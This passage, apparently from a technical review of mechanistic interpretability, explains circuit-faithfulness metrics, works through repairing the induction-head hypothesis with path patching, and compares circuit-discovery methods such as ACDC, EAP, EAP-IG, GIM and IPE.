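The benchmark estimates the integrals from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, joining the points with straight lines. Large circuits dominate the result because the range from 10% to 100% makes up nine tenths of the interval, although the circuits people can hope to understand are usually much smaller. If every circuit up to 50% of the edges recovered nothing, CMD would be only about 0.75, because the estimate assumes a steady improvement between 50% and the full network. Random circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small also score 0.75.

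CPR has no upper limit, but a circuit that makes the model much better at a task is a poor description of how the model normally performs it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, lists a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for one search method on the Mary-and-John task in the model Gemma-2 2B. The two scores must come from different series of circuits, because CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1.

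CMD is the closer of the two to the AUE. From the definition of f,

|1 − f(C)| = |m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(∅)|

For one pair of inputs, if δ is the absolute change in logit difference, this equals AUE / ATE, the proportion of the effect left unexplained. In both cases, the researcher gives counterfactual values to everything outside the hypothesis, and overshooting counts as an error.

The AUE evaluates one hypothesis, whereas CMD evaluates a search method over many circuit sizes. CMD also uses only the logit difference and doesn't apply to hypotheses that need separate copies of a component for different paths. If the researcher averages m over prompts before calculating f, errors on different prompts can cancel. The AUE prevents this by taking the size of each error before averaging.

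### What to report with an AUE

A report of an AUE should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement:

- The computational graph and the rule that defines P, including whether they distinguish token positions.
- How the researcher drew x_r and x_c, and which prompts they left out.
- The dissimilarity measure, including any limits on its values and, for KL divergence, which prediction comes first.
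- The AUE and the ATE in their original units, along with the proportion explained and the reason for any other denominator.
- The number of pairs, a confidence interval, and whether the researcher decided on the number in advance.
- The median, a high percentile and the largest error, with examples of the pairs that produced the largest errors.
- How many hypotheses the researcher tested on the same pairs.

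When a researcher tests many hypotheses, the best score is likely to be partly luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends either correcting the confidence intervals or stating that they are optimistic. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of hypotheses, so a researcher who has tested 20 would need a 99.75% interval for each to have 95% confidence in all of them. Alternatively, the researcher can choose a hypothesis using one set of pairs and measure its AUE on another.

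## Repairing a failing hypothesis: induction heads worked through

A researcher who gets a low proportion explained knows that the hypothesis leaves out important paths, but not which ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how to look for them, using a well-known account of how transformers copy repeated text. The account explained only 28.2% of the effect in their first test, but 73.5% after three rounds of repairs.

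Induction is a model's tendency to continue a repeated token the way the text continued it before. After [A][B] ... [A], the model predicts [B]. Given only "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

Elhage and colleagues explained induction with two attention heads. Let i be the position of the second [A] and j the position of [B].

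1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from j to j − 1, where the first [A] is. It adds a vector to the stream at j that means "the token before this one was [A]".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at i has a query for [A], which matches the key at j. The head attends to j, copies the token there and raises the logit of [B].

Elhage and colleagues noted that more complex versions were possible. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to measure how far the minimal version goes.

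### The model and the baseline

The worked example uses a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The relevant heads were found by looking at attention patterns on the text "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". The tokenizer splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley", so an induction head should attend from a later "D" to the first "urs". Heads 1.5 and 1.6 did this, and head 0.0 attended mainly to the previous token.

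The test data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts that the model had not seen in training. The counterfactual input was another random text, and δ was the absolute change in loss on the correct next token. For the baseline, the researchers fed x_c to every path through head 1.5 or head 1.6 and x_r to every other path. This changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, equivalent to roughly doubling or halving the probability of the correct token.

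That error of 0.702 counts as 0% explained. The percentages below are therefore shares of the two heads' whole effect on the loss in ordinary web text, including anything they do besides induction. The minimal account could be completely right about induction and still score well below 100%.

### Testing the minimal account

One of the study's examples is a song lyric containing "I missed you so bad I missed you so". The model predicts "much" after the first "so" but correctly predicts "bad" after the second. Here [A] is "so" and [B] is "bad".

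The researchers divided the account into three claims, one for each input of the induction heads, and then tested all three together.

| Hypothesis | Input it restricts | Paths to that input that keep x_r | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-V | Value at j | From the token at j, skipping the first layer | 64.1% |
| Direct-Q | Query at i | From the token at i, skipping the first layer | 48.7% |
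| PTH-K | Key at j | Through head 0.0, from any token up to j | 53.3% |
| All-Initial | All three | All of the above | 28.2% |

In the test of Direct-V, the queries and keys still receive x_r along every path, so the heads attend where they normally would and the patch affects only what they copy. The tests of Direct-Q and PTH-K also each leave two inputs intact. All-Initial restricts all three inputs at once, so its test combines the disturbances from the separate tests, and it scores lowest. In the lyric it keeps only 15 paths: one to the value, one to the query and 13 to the key.

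The errors overlap, however. Multiplying the unexplained proportions by 0.702 gives errors of 0.25 for Direct-V, 0.36 for Direct-Q and 0.33 for PTH-K. These add up to 0.94, but the joint error is 0.50. A value affects the head's output only if the head attends to it, so once a damaged query has shifted the head's attention away from "bad", damaging the value there adds little error.

### Round one: other routes from the same tokens

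The first repair was based on the attention patterns, which show that several first-layer heads attend substantially from a token to itself. The output of such a head is largely a fixed transformation of that token, so the induction heads could have learned to read the token through these heads as well as directly. Under All-Initial, nearly all of the routes through these heads received x_c.

The researchers therefore added paths through each of the eight first-layer heads, from token i to the query and from token j to the value. To test the query, they computed it from a spliced text with the reference token at i and counterfactual tokens everywhere else. For the key, they included paths from token j − 1 through all eight heads. They dropped the tokens before j − 1 because head 0.0 seemed to attend to them little.

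The value's score rose from 64.1% to 86.2%, the query's from 48.7% to 72.6%, and the joint score to 48.6%. But the key's score only reached 55.8%, and the researchers concluded that the tokens they had dropped were useful after all. That conclusion would have been easier to check if they had tested the added heads and the dropped tokens separately, since a gain from one could have hidden a loss from the other.

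### Round two: matching more than one token

Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but other first-layer heads, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. This suggested that the model might match longer patterns, such as [A1][A2][B] ... [A1][A2]. In the lyric, "missed you so" would be much better evidence for "bad" than "so" alone, because "so" can precede many different words.

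To test this, the researchers let the key draw on the three tokens before j, and the query on token i and the two before it. Three tokens was the shortest window that performed well. The score rose from 52.5% to 59.5% with only the queries and keys restricted, and from 48.6% to 55.2% with the values restricted too.

The errors also overlap. Restricting the value loses 13.8 points when the queries and keys are intact, but only 3.9 when they already have the restrictions from the first round. A researcher who repaired the inputs in order of their separate scores could work hard on an input that hardly affects the joint result.

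### Round three: signed errors and parroting

By now the hypothesis, called All-Long, contained every path that induction should need, and it still missed nearly half of the heads' effect. The researchers suspected that the heads were doing something else as well. To find out what, they used path patching attribution, which measures the error on a single reference input and keeps its sign:

Attribution = E[loss of the patched run] − loss of the original run

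Both losses are for the token that actually follows x_r. The average is over many counterfactual inputs x_c, while x_r stays fixed. A positive value means the patched run predicts this token worse than the original model, so the omitted paths normally help the prediction, while a negative value means they normally hurt it.

If the original model gives one token a probability of 20% and the patched run gives it 5%, the attribution is +1.39. If another token goes from 2% to 5%, the attribution is −0.92. The AUE would count both as errors and average their absolute values, giving 1.15.

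The researchers coloured each token of a newspaper article by its attribution for head 1.5. The article mentions "the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the original model assigns a high probability to "Folk", as induction predicts, but the next word is "Jazz". The patched run is worse at induction, so it gives "Folk" a lower probability and has a *lower* loss on "Jazz". This difference between the runs shows that All-Long still omits some of the head's induction, even though the omission improves the prediction here.

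The losses that rose also tended to be on tokens that had already appeared in the article, such as "Newport" and "Bat", the start of the musician Jon Batiste's surname. Induction might explain the second "Newport", since "the" comes before it both times. It is less likely to explain "Bat", because the name first follows "Jon" and later "Mr."

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 also makes tokens that have already appeared more likely to be predicted again, whatever the preceding token. They call this parroting. The head could do this by attending to each earlier token in proportion to how often such tokens repeated in the training data, then copying it. In another text, head 1.5 repeatedly attended to "Brazil" and "UFC" from many positions, which fits this proposal.

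### Splitting the data

To separate the two behaviours, the researchers measured All-Long on two subsets of the data. The induction subset contains predictions made after tokens for which induction is generally useful. The repeats subset contains predictions where the next token has already occurred in the text and isn't one of the 200 most common tokens. The figures appear to be for head 1.5 alone, since the baseline on the full data is 0.432 rather than 0.702.

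| | Full data | Induction subset | Repeats subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of All-Long | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.777 |
| Baseline error | 0.432 | 0.907 | 1.444 |
| Proportion explained | 43.5% | 75.9% | 46.2% |

All-Long explains about three quarters of the head's effect where induction is useful, and less than half elsewhere. This supports the idea that the missing paths mostly carry something other than induction.

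The evidence that they carry parroting is weaker. The absolute error is more than three times as large on the repeats subset as on the full data, but so is the head's total effect, and the proportion explained is slightly higher on the repeats. The subset also includes repeats that induction predicts. Because it contains only tokens that did repeat, it excludes cases where parroting raised the probability of a repeat that did not occur. A better test would have used only repeats with no matching token before them.

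### The final repair

To attend to "Brazil" because it is "Brazil", as the parroting proposal suggests, head 1.5 needs a key that identifies the token at j. All-Long gave the key information only about the tokens *before* j, which is all that induction requires. The researchers therefore added the missing paths from token j to head 1.5's key, both the direct path and those through the first-layer heads. The joint score rose by 18.3 points to 73.5%.

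| Joint hypothesis | Main addition | Proportion explained | Loss left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Initial | Minimal account | 28.2% | 0.50 |
| All-Positional | The same tokens through other first-layer heads | 48.6% | 0.36 |
| All-Long | Three-token windows for queries and keys | 55.2% | 0.31 |
| All-Final | The token at j in head 1.5's key | 73.5% | 0.19 |

The gain may not all come from parroting. Contributions to an attention score add before the softmax, so their effects on the attention weights multiply. Suppose a matching previous token adds 3 to a score, and being a name adds 1. A token with only the match gets about 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, a name without the match gets 2.7 times, and a name with the match gets 55 times. So the added paths could also help the head do induction more strongly on some tokens than on others. Separating the two effects would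 require All-Final's scores on the subsets, but the researchers give only its score on the full data.

### An earlier attempt on the same kind of model

Redwood Research had already analyzed induction in a model of the same design in its 2022 *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The minimal account recovered 51% of the loss for the query, 79% for the key and 90% for the value, but only 35% for all three together. Adding routes through the other first-layer heads raised the joint score to 62%, and a three-token window raised it to 76%.

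The 2022 scores are higher partly because the researchers tested only predictions after tokens prone to induction. They also measured the net change in loss, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. They selected a token if predictions based on which tokens usually follow it improved, on average, when they also took into account what had followed it earlier in the same text. The selection did not depend on whether induction gave the right answer in a particular case, so it did not exclude induction's failures.

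The next repair differed from the later study's. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. For instance, head 0.2 attends from "Democratic" to all the other occurrences of the word. The 2022 test took the first-layer attention patterns from an unrelated text, which destroyed this behaviour. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unrestricted raised the score to 91%, but the hypothesis then specified very little about them.

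The researchers therefore made the hypothesis more specific again. All copies of a token enter the first layer with the same content, so a head that attends to the copies produces the same output as one that attends only to the current token. They replaced three heads' real outputs with the outputs expected under this simplification, restricted the previous-token head again, and got 86%. This is five points lower than before, but the new hypothesis specifies what the three heads contribute. A repair can usefully begin with a broad hypothesis that works and then narrow it.

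### A procedure for repairs

The two studies suggest a general way to proceed when a hypothesis fails:

1. Calculate the signed error for each token and look at the largest errors in both directions. Averages over whole texts would have hidden the difference between "Newport" and "Jazz".
2. Guess what the tokens with large errors have in common, and split the data so that this guess predicts a different score on each part.
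3. Work out what information the suspected mechanism needs, and which of the paths that could carry it are missing from P.
4. Add the smallest set of paths that would supply it, changing one thing at a time.
5. Test the new hypothesis on fresh data, both where the repair should help and where it shouldn't.

One way to split the data is by type of text. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied another two-layer model without MLP layers and found that its two induction heads looked nearly alike on general text. On computer code, one head mattered more than the other, and removing it did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters. A hypothesis that treats both heads alike, as All-Long does, could miss such a difference.

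*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing induction heads does more damage to tokens later in the text, presumably because there is more earlier text to copy from. A test on the first 300 tokens might therefore understate the heads' effect in long documents.

### Fitting the hypothesis to the data

Each repair responds to errors the researcher has already seen, so a better score may reflect accidents of the test data. This risk is small in the induction study because the researchers tested only about a dozen hypotheses on 30 million tokens (100,000 texts of 300 tokens each). The texts were new to the model, but the study doesn't describe a separate set for testing the final hypothesis.

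The risk grows when there is little data or the repairs are specific. The last refinement in the 2022 study covered cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token, such as after quotation marks or "a". A hand-written list of these exceptions raised the joint score from 86% to 89%. The researchers admit that the rule is partly wrong, and a list compiled from examples may well do worse on text from another source.

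The simplest protection is to hold some data back. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes finding circuits on 500 examples and evaluating them on the rest. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) held back whole tasks. They used 26 tasks to identify one type of attention head, then measured the effect of removing heads on 11 other tasks plus eight new ones. This is a more demanding test because new examples of the same task can share that task's peculiarities.

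If the search for paths involves chance, repeating it also helps. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select. To check that their comparisons could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Removing components confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules, and the method found the difference. Someone repairing a hypothesis could test their method in the same way, on a model where the mechanism missing from the hypothesis is already known.

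Fresh data can't correct a tendency to add too many paths, because extra paths usually bring the patched run closer to the original on new texts as well as old ones. A fair comparison would add a similar number of other paths and measure how much the score rises. For All-Final, one such control would add the same paths to head 1.6, where the researchers had not proposed any parroting. Fresh data also can't show that a repair is correctly named, since paths that carry several kinds of information at once will carry them in new texts too.

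### What remains unexplained

All-Final leaves 26.5% of the baseline error, or about 0.19 per token. An error of that size changes the probability of the right token by roughly a fifth. Because 0.19 is an average, a few badly predicted tokens could account for most of it.

Some of the remaining unexplained effect probably comes from paths that the hypothesis still excludes, such as those from tokens outside the three-token windows. Some may be a side effect of the test, because the excluded paths carry information from another text, which could create false matches and draw attention to the wrong place. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also accept that they may not have identified everything the heads do.

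Later research makes that likely and supports two of the repairs. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer transformers that predict sequences generated by random rules. They showed that an induction circuit can give each earlier position a weight that grows exponentially with the number of tokens before it that match the most recent ones. If each match adds 2 to the attention score, a position with two matches gets a weight of about 55, one with a single match gets 7.4, and one with none gets 1.

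A hundred positions without a match would together outweigh the exact match. They would contribute a count of the tokens that had appeared so far. This is close to parroting, but it lacks the preference for tokens that tend to repeat. A single mechanism might therefore produce short matches, long matches and something like parroting, in proportions that depend on the text. The trained models' attention patterns agreed with the theory, but the sequences were artificial.

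*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found the same preference for longer matches in a much larger model reading novels. Of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads, 107 strongly favoured tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and 101 of these paid markedly more attention if the match was longer. Averaged over all heads, a token after a one-token match got 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance. This rose to 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a longer one, so the second token accounted for most of the increase. Oskin also found that nearly every head spread its attention over several operations. The study measured attention without any patching, so it doesn't establish how much each operation affects the output.

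*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides interventional evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When the model completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the heads involved attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the feature for aunt and uncle names in the heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". On a similar prompt, they found a general bias towards name tokens, which resembles head 1.5's attention to "Brazil" and "UFC".

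Some heads copy meanings instead of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name, even into another language. After they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated exactly. A few heads seemed to do both. The path patching study measured loss on the exact next token. A correct paraphrase does not lower that loss, so the measure could hide the contribution of heads that copy meanings.

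Heads with several functions can also make induction seem more important than it is. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from 12 language models and tested how well the models could still infer a task from ten examples in the prompt. Performance fell more than it did when they removed random heads. But some induction heads also ranked highly as function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, these heads accounted for most of the apparent effect of induction. When the researchers spared them, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones.

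## Finding candidate paths

The induction study began with an account that other researchers had published. Most behaviours have no such account, so researchers first have to find paths worth testing. They can trace connections by hand or use an automatic search that scores heads, edges or whole paths.

### Tracing back from the output

Wang and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John behaviour back from the logits towards the input. They looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they measured the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, excluding any effect that passed through other heads. The receiver was either the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The reference was a normal prompt, and the counterfactual was the same prompt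 with three unrelated names.

One measurement takes four passes through the model:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the reference prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the reference prompt again, giving the sender its counterfactual output and freezing every other head at its output from pass 2. Recompute the MLP layers and the layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. Save the value that the receiver would take.
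4. Run the reference prompt once more with the receiver set to the saved value. Recompute everything after the receiver as usual, including the heads, and record the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the heads in pass 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that goes through a third head. In pass 4 nothing after the receiver is frozen, so the change can travel from the receiver to the output by any route. With a single receiver, this tests the hypothesis that all paths using the connection from the sender to that receiver are unimportant. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts, so testing all 144 heads against one receiver took at least 28,800 measurements.

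Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most when the final residual stream was the receiver. These are the name-copying heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's value and output weights, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to.

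The researchers then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". The key at "Mary" can't contain information about either mention of "John", because both come later and a transformer's streams carry information only forwards. The query comes from the last token, after both mentions, so Wang and colleagues searched for senders that affect the name movers' queries. They found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four connections made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers named these four heads "S-inhibition heads" because they suppress attention to the subject, "John".

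These heads could be identifying either a name or a position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on edited prompts. The table shows the resulting logit difference in favour of the right name.

| Name signalled as the subject | Original position | Other name's position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
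| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the logit difference, but position has the larger effect. In a simple additive fit to these results, reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by about 4.6, and reversing the name signal lowers it by about 2.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so earlier heads must already have brought the position of the first "John" to that token. A search for senders to the S-inhibition heads' values found four heads. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John", "went". A search for senders to the induction heads' keys then found two previous-token heads. Unusually, the induction heads here help to signal where the first "John" is instead of predicting "went".

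The complete circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Receiver in the search that found them |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits, with the opposite effect |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
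| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Logits, after disabling the name movers |

This process gives the researcher some idea of where each head is and what it does. But the researcher has to make many decisions by hand, such as which receiver to examine next and how large an effect has to be to count. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads using a 2% threshold that they call arbitrary. They also didn't trace the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all of the layers except the first.

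### Adding heads in order of their effect

Ranking the heads takes less work. In the number experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already measured how much GPT-2 small's predictions change when only one head receives a prompt with a different number. To build a hypothesis, they first treated every head as unimportant, then added heads back in order of this effect, starting with the largest. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 alone recovered 72.8%, and eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%.

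Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this greedy method "not at all optimal" and suggest using its results as a starting point. The method ranks each head while all the others work normally, so two heads that carry the same signal may both rank low because either can replace the other. If both rank high, the second may add little once the first is in the hypothesis.

Measuring the remaining heads again after each addition would avoid such duplicates. Choosing eight heads this way would take 144 + 143 + ... + 137 = 1,124 tests instead of 144. This method could still miss two heads that help only together, because it tests adding one head at a time.

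### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated tracing back from the output. Its algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with every edge in the circuit and works from the output towards the input. At each component, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, replacing their values with counterfactual ones. ACDC leaves an edge out if removing it raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a threshold τ, and otherwise puts it back.

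The two-layer network with f0(x) = 2x and f1(a) = a² shows how this works. With x_r = 1 and x_c = 2, the original output is 12 and the total effect is 30. The table uses the absolute change in the output instead of KL divergence and sets τ to 5.

| Edge tested | Output without it | Error | Increase in error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 → output | 39 | 27 | 27 | Keep |
| f0 → output | 14 | 2 | 2 | Remove |
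| x → output | 15 | 3 | 1 | Remove |
| f0 → f1 | 31 | 19 | 16 | Keep |
| x → f1 | 22 | 10 | 7 | Keep |
| x → f0 | 31 | 19 | 16 | Keep |

ACDC keeps the two paths through f1. The final error is 3, so this hypothesis explains 90% of the effect on this pair. But τ limits only the error from each removal, so in a network with thousands of edges, many small errors can add up to a large one.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. If two edges cancel each other, a path hypothesis could leave out both, but ACDC keeps them because removing either one alone changes the output.

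Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and it recovered all five types of component in their circuit. Results on other tasks depended heavily on the choice of counterfactual inputs and error measure. For example, ACDC recovered the Mary-and-John circuit less well with the logit difference than with KL divergence.

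### Estimating every edge from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a way to generate hypotheses that researchers would then check more rigorously. He estimated that it tests every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster than real patching.

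Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, edge attribution patching (EAP) calculates

score(u → v) = (u(x_c) − u(x_r)) · ∂m/∂v_in

Here u(x) is u's output on input x, v_in is the input to v, and m is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. The gradient comes from the reference run. The dot product estimates how much m would change under a real patch. All edges into v add their values to the same input, so they share one gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every edge. EAP averages the absolute value of each edge's score over many pairs and keeps the edges with the highest averages.

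The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the value on the edge. In the two-layer network, f1 squares an input of 3, where the slope is 6. Moving from x_r to x_c raises the value on the edge f0 → f1 from 2 to 4, so EAP estimates an effect of 2 × 6 = 12. The real effect is 16, because the slope increases as the input to f1 grows.

EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), a later version, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. The input to f1 goes from 3 to 6 when the whole input changes, and the average slope over this range is 9. The table compares the methods on the four edges that each belong to only one path.

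| Edge | Real patch | EAP | EAP-IG, with many points |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f0 → output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x → f1 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| f0 → f1 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| Sum | 26 | 21 | 30 |

The EAP-IG scores add up to the total effect of 30. The score for f0 → f1 is 18, halfway between 16, the effect when all other paths receive x_r, and 20, the effect when they receive x_c. So EAP-IG divides the interaction equally between the two edges into f1. This is exact here because the layer squares its input, but only approximate in a real network.

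EAP can be far off in real models too. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the effects of real patches in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small but poor for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream, where a patch makes a larger change.

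KL divergence doesn't work with EAP. It reaches its minimum of zero when the patched and original predictions are identical, so its gradient at the reference run is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as the logit difference.

Another problem comes from the softmax in attention. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens with identical values. If the attention score of one token falls, the head attends more to the other and its output stays the same. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) calls this attention self-repair. It makes the gradient vanish even though the two scores matter together. Patching either score alone also has no effect, so replacing the gradient estimate with real single patches wouldn't solve the problem.

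Their method, GIM, calculates the gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, so the two tokens no longer hide each other's effect. It also treats the scaling in layer normalisation as fixed and halves gradients where two values that depend on the same input are multiplied. For instance, if x = 3, then 4x · 5x = 180, so setting x to zero lowers the product by 180, but the estimate from the unhalved gradient is 360.

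### How the edge searches compare

In the *MIB* benchmark, CMD measures how far circuits of many sizes are from the full model (0 is best), and CPR measures how much of the preference for the right answer they recover (higher is better). The table shows scores on the Mary-and-John task for GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5. The CMD scores for real edge patching and the CPR scores for random edges come from Brunello and colleagues, and the rest come from Arad and colleagues.

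| Method | GPT-2 CMD | GPT-2 CPR | Qwen CMD | Qwen CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Real patch of each edge | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Selection of stable edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |

Most of these methods do about equally well by CMD on GPT-2 small. On Qwen-2.5, real patches do much worse than the gradient estimates meant to approximate them. Measuring individual edges more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better set of edges.

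The last two methods were entries in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method called edge pruning. The other entry recalculates EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the data and drops edges that help in some resamples but hurt in others. It also reserves part of the circuit for the edges with the largest positive scores, and uses an optimisation program to choose the final set of edges.

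Edge pruning searches for a whole set of edges at once. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes using gradients to learn a mask that determines which edges keep their reference values. Whether the method keeps an edge depends on the other edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger than those in most automated searches, edge pruning found circuits that matched the full model's performance with 0.04% of the edges.

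GIM has an average CPR of 2.13 across the benchmark's models and tasks, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG. Its CMD is about the same. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. This matters for CPR but not for CMD, because they kept the sign of each score for CPR and used only its size for CMD. GIM therefore has no clear advantage for someone who wants to reproduce the full model's behaviour, including its errors.

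The competition's results don't include ACDC. In the original comparison by Syed and colleagues, EAP recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. They point out that human-found circuits are imperfect, and recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

More recent evidence favours ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of the same size on their copying task, in models with more than 160 million parameters. ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2–15%. This may not contradict the benchmark, because large circuits dominate its average. A method can rank edges well enough to build a good circuit from 20% of them but fail to identify the few that a very small circuit needs. I would therefore give the matched-size comparison more weight when the aim is a hypothesis a person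 can understand.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) provide software for 13 search methods and recommend EAP-IG as the default. They tested six of the methods, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, across four model families. They have validated the other seven only on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small.

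### Searching for whole paths

Isolating Path Effects (IPE), by Brunello and colleagues, scores complete paths instead of edges. It calculates how a change passes through each component on a path:

Δ_out = f(input + Δ_in) − f(input)

Here f is the component, input is its usual input on the reference prompt, and Δ_in is the change arriving from the previous component. Δ_out becomes the next component's Δ_in. The first Δ_in is the difference between the starting node's counterfactual and reference outputs. IPE adds the last Δ_out to the final residual stream and calculates the new prediction.

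IPE starts its search at the logits. For each component with a direct edge to them, it replaces the component's output along that edge alone with its output on the counterfactual prompt, then scores the effect. This score rises when the counterfactual prompt's answer becomes more likely and the original answer less likely. If the score reaches a threshold, IPE tries extending the path backwards by one component, and repeats this until the path reaches the input.

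Searching forwards would let IPE reuse earlier calculations. But a path that hasn't reached the output has no score of its own, and measuring its effect through everything downstream would require a full run of the model. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating this effect with gradients instead, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where a wrong decision rules out the most paths.

The backward search assumes that a longer path has no more effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when paths cancel. Suppose two paths bring x and −x to the same component. Its input is always zero, so replacing its output with the counterfactual one changes nothing, and the search stops there. Yet either longer path would have an effect by itself. Missing both does little harm if the aim is to find a small set of paths that reproduces the output, but it leaves out part of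 the mechanism.

With a threshold of 0.0001, IPE found paths containing 97.5% of the nodes in the Mary-and-John circuit and 47.6% of its edges. These figures don't account for what IPE found outside the known circuit, so a search that returned every node in the model would score 100% on nodes. With a lower threshold, IPE finds more of the known circuit, but the number of paths and the computation required grow exponentially.

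Part of the mismatch in edges may come from the different graphs, because IPE treats each MLP layer between two heads as a separate step and Wang and colleagues did not.

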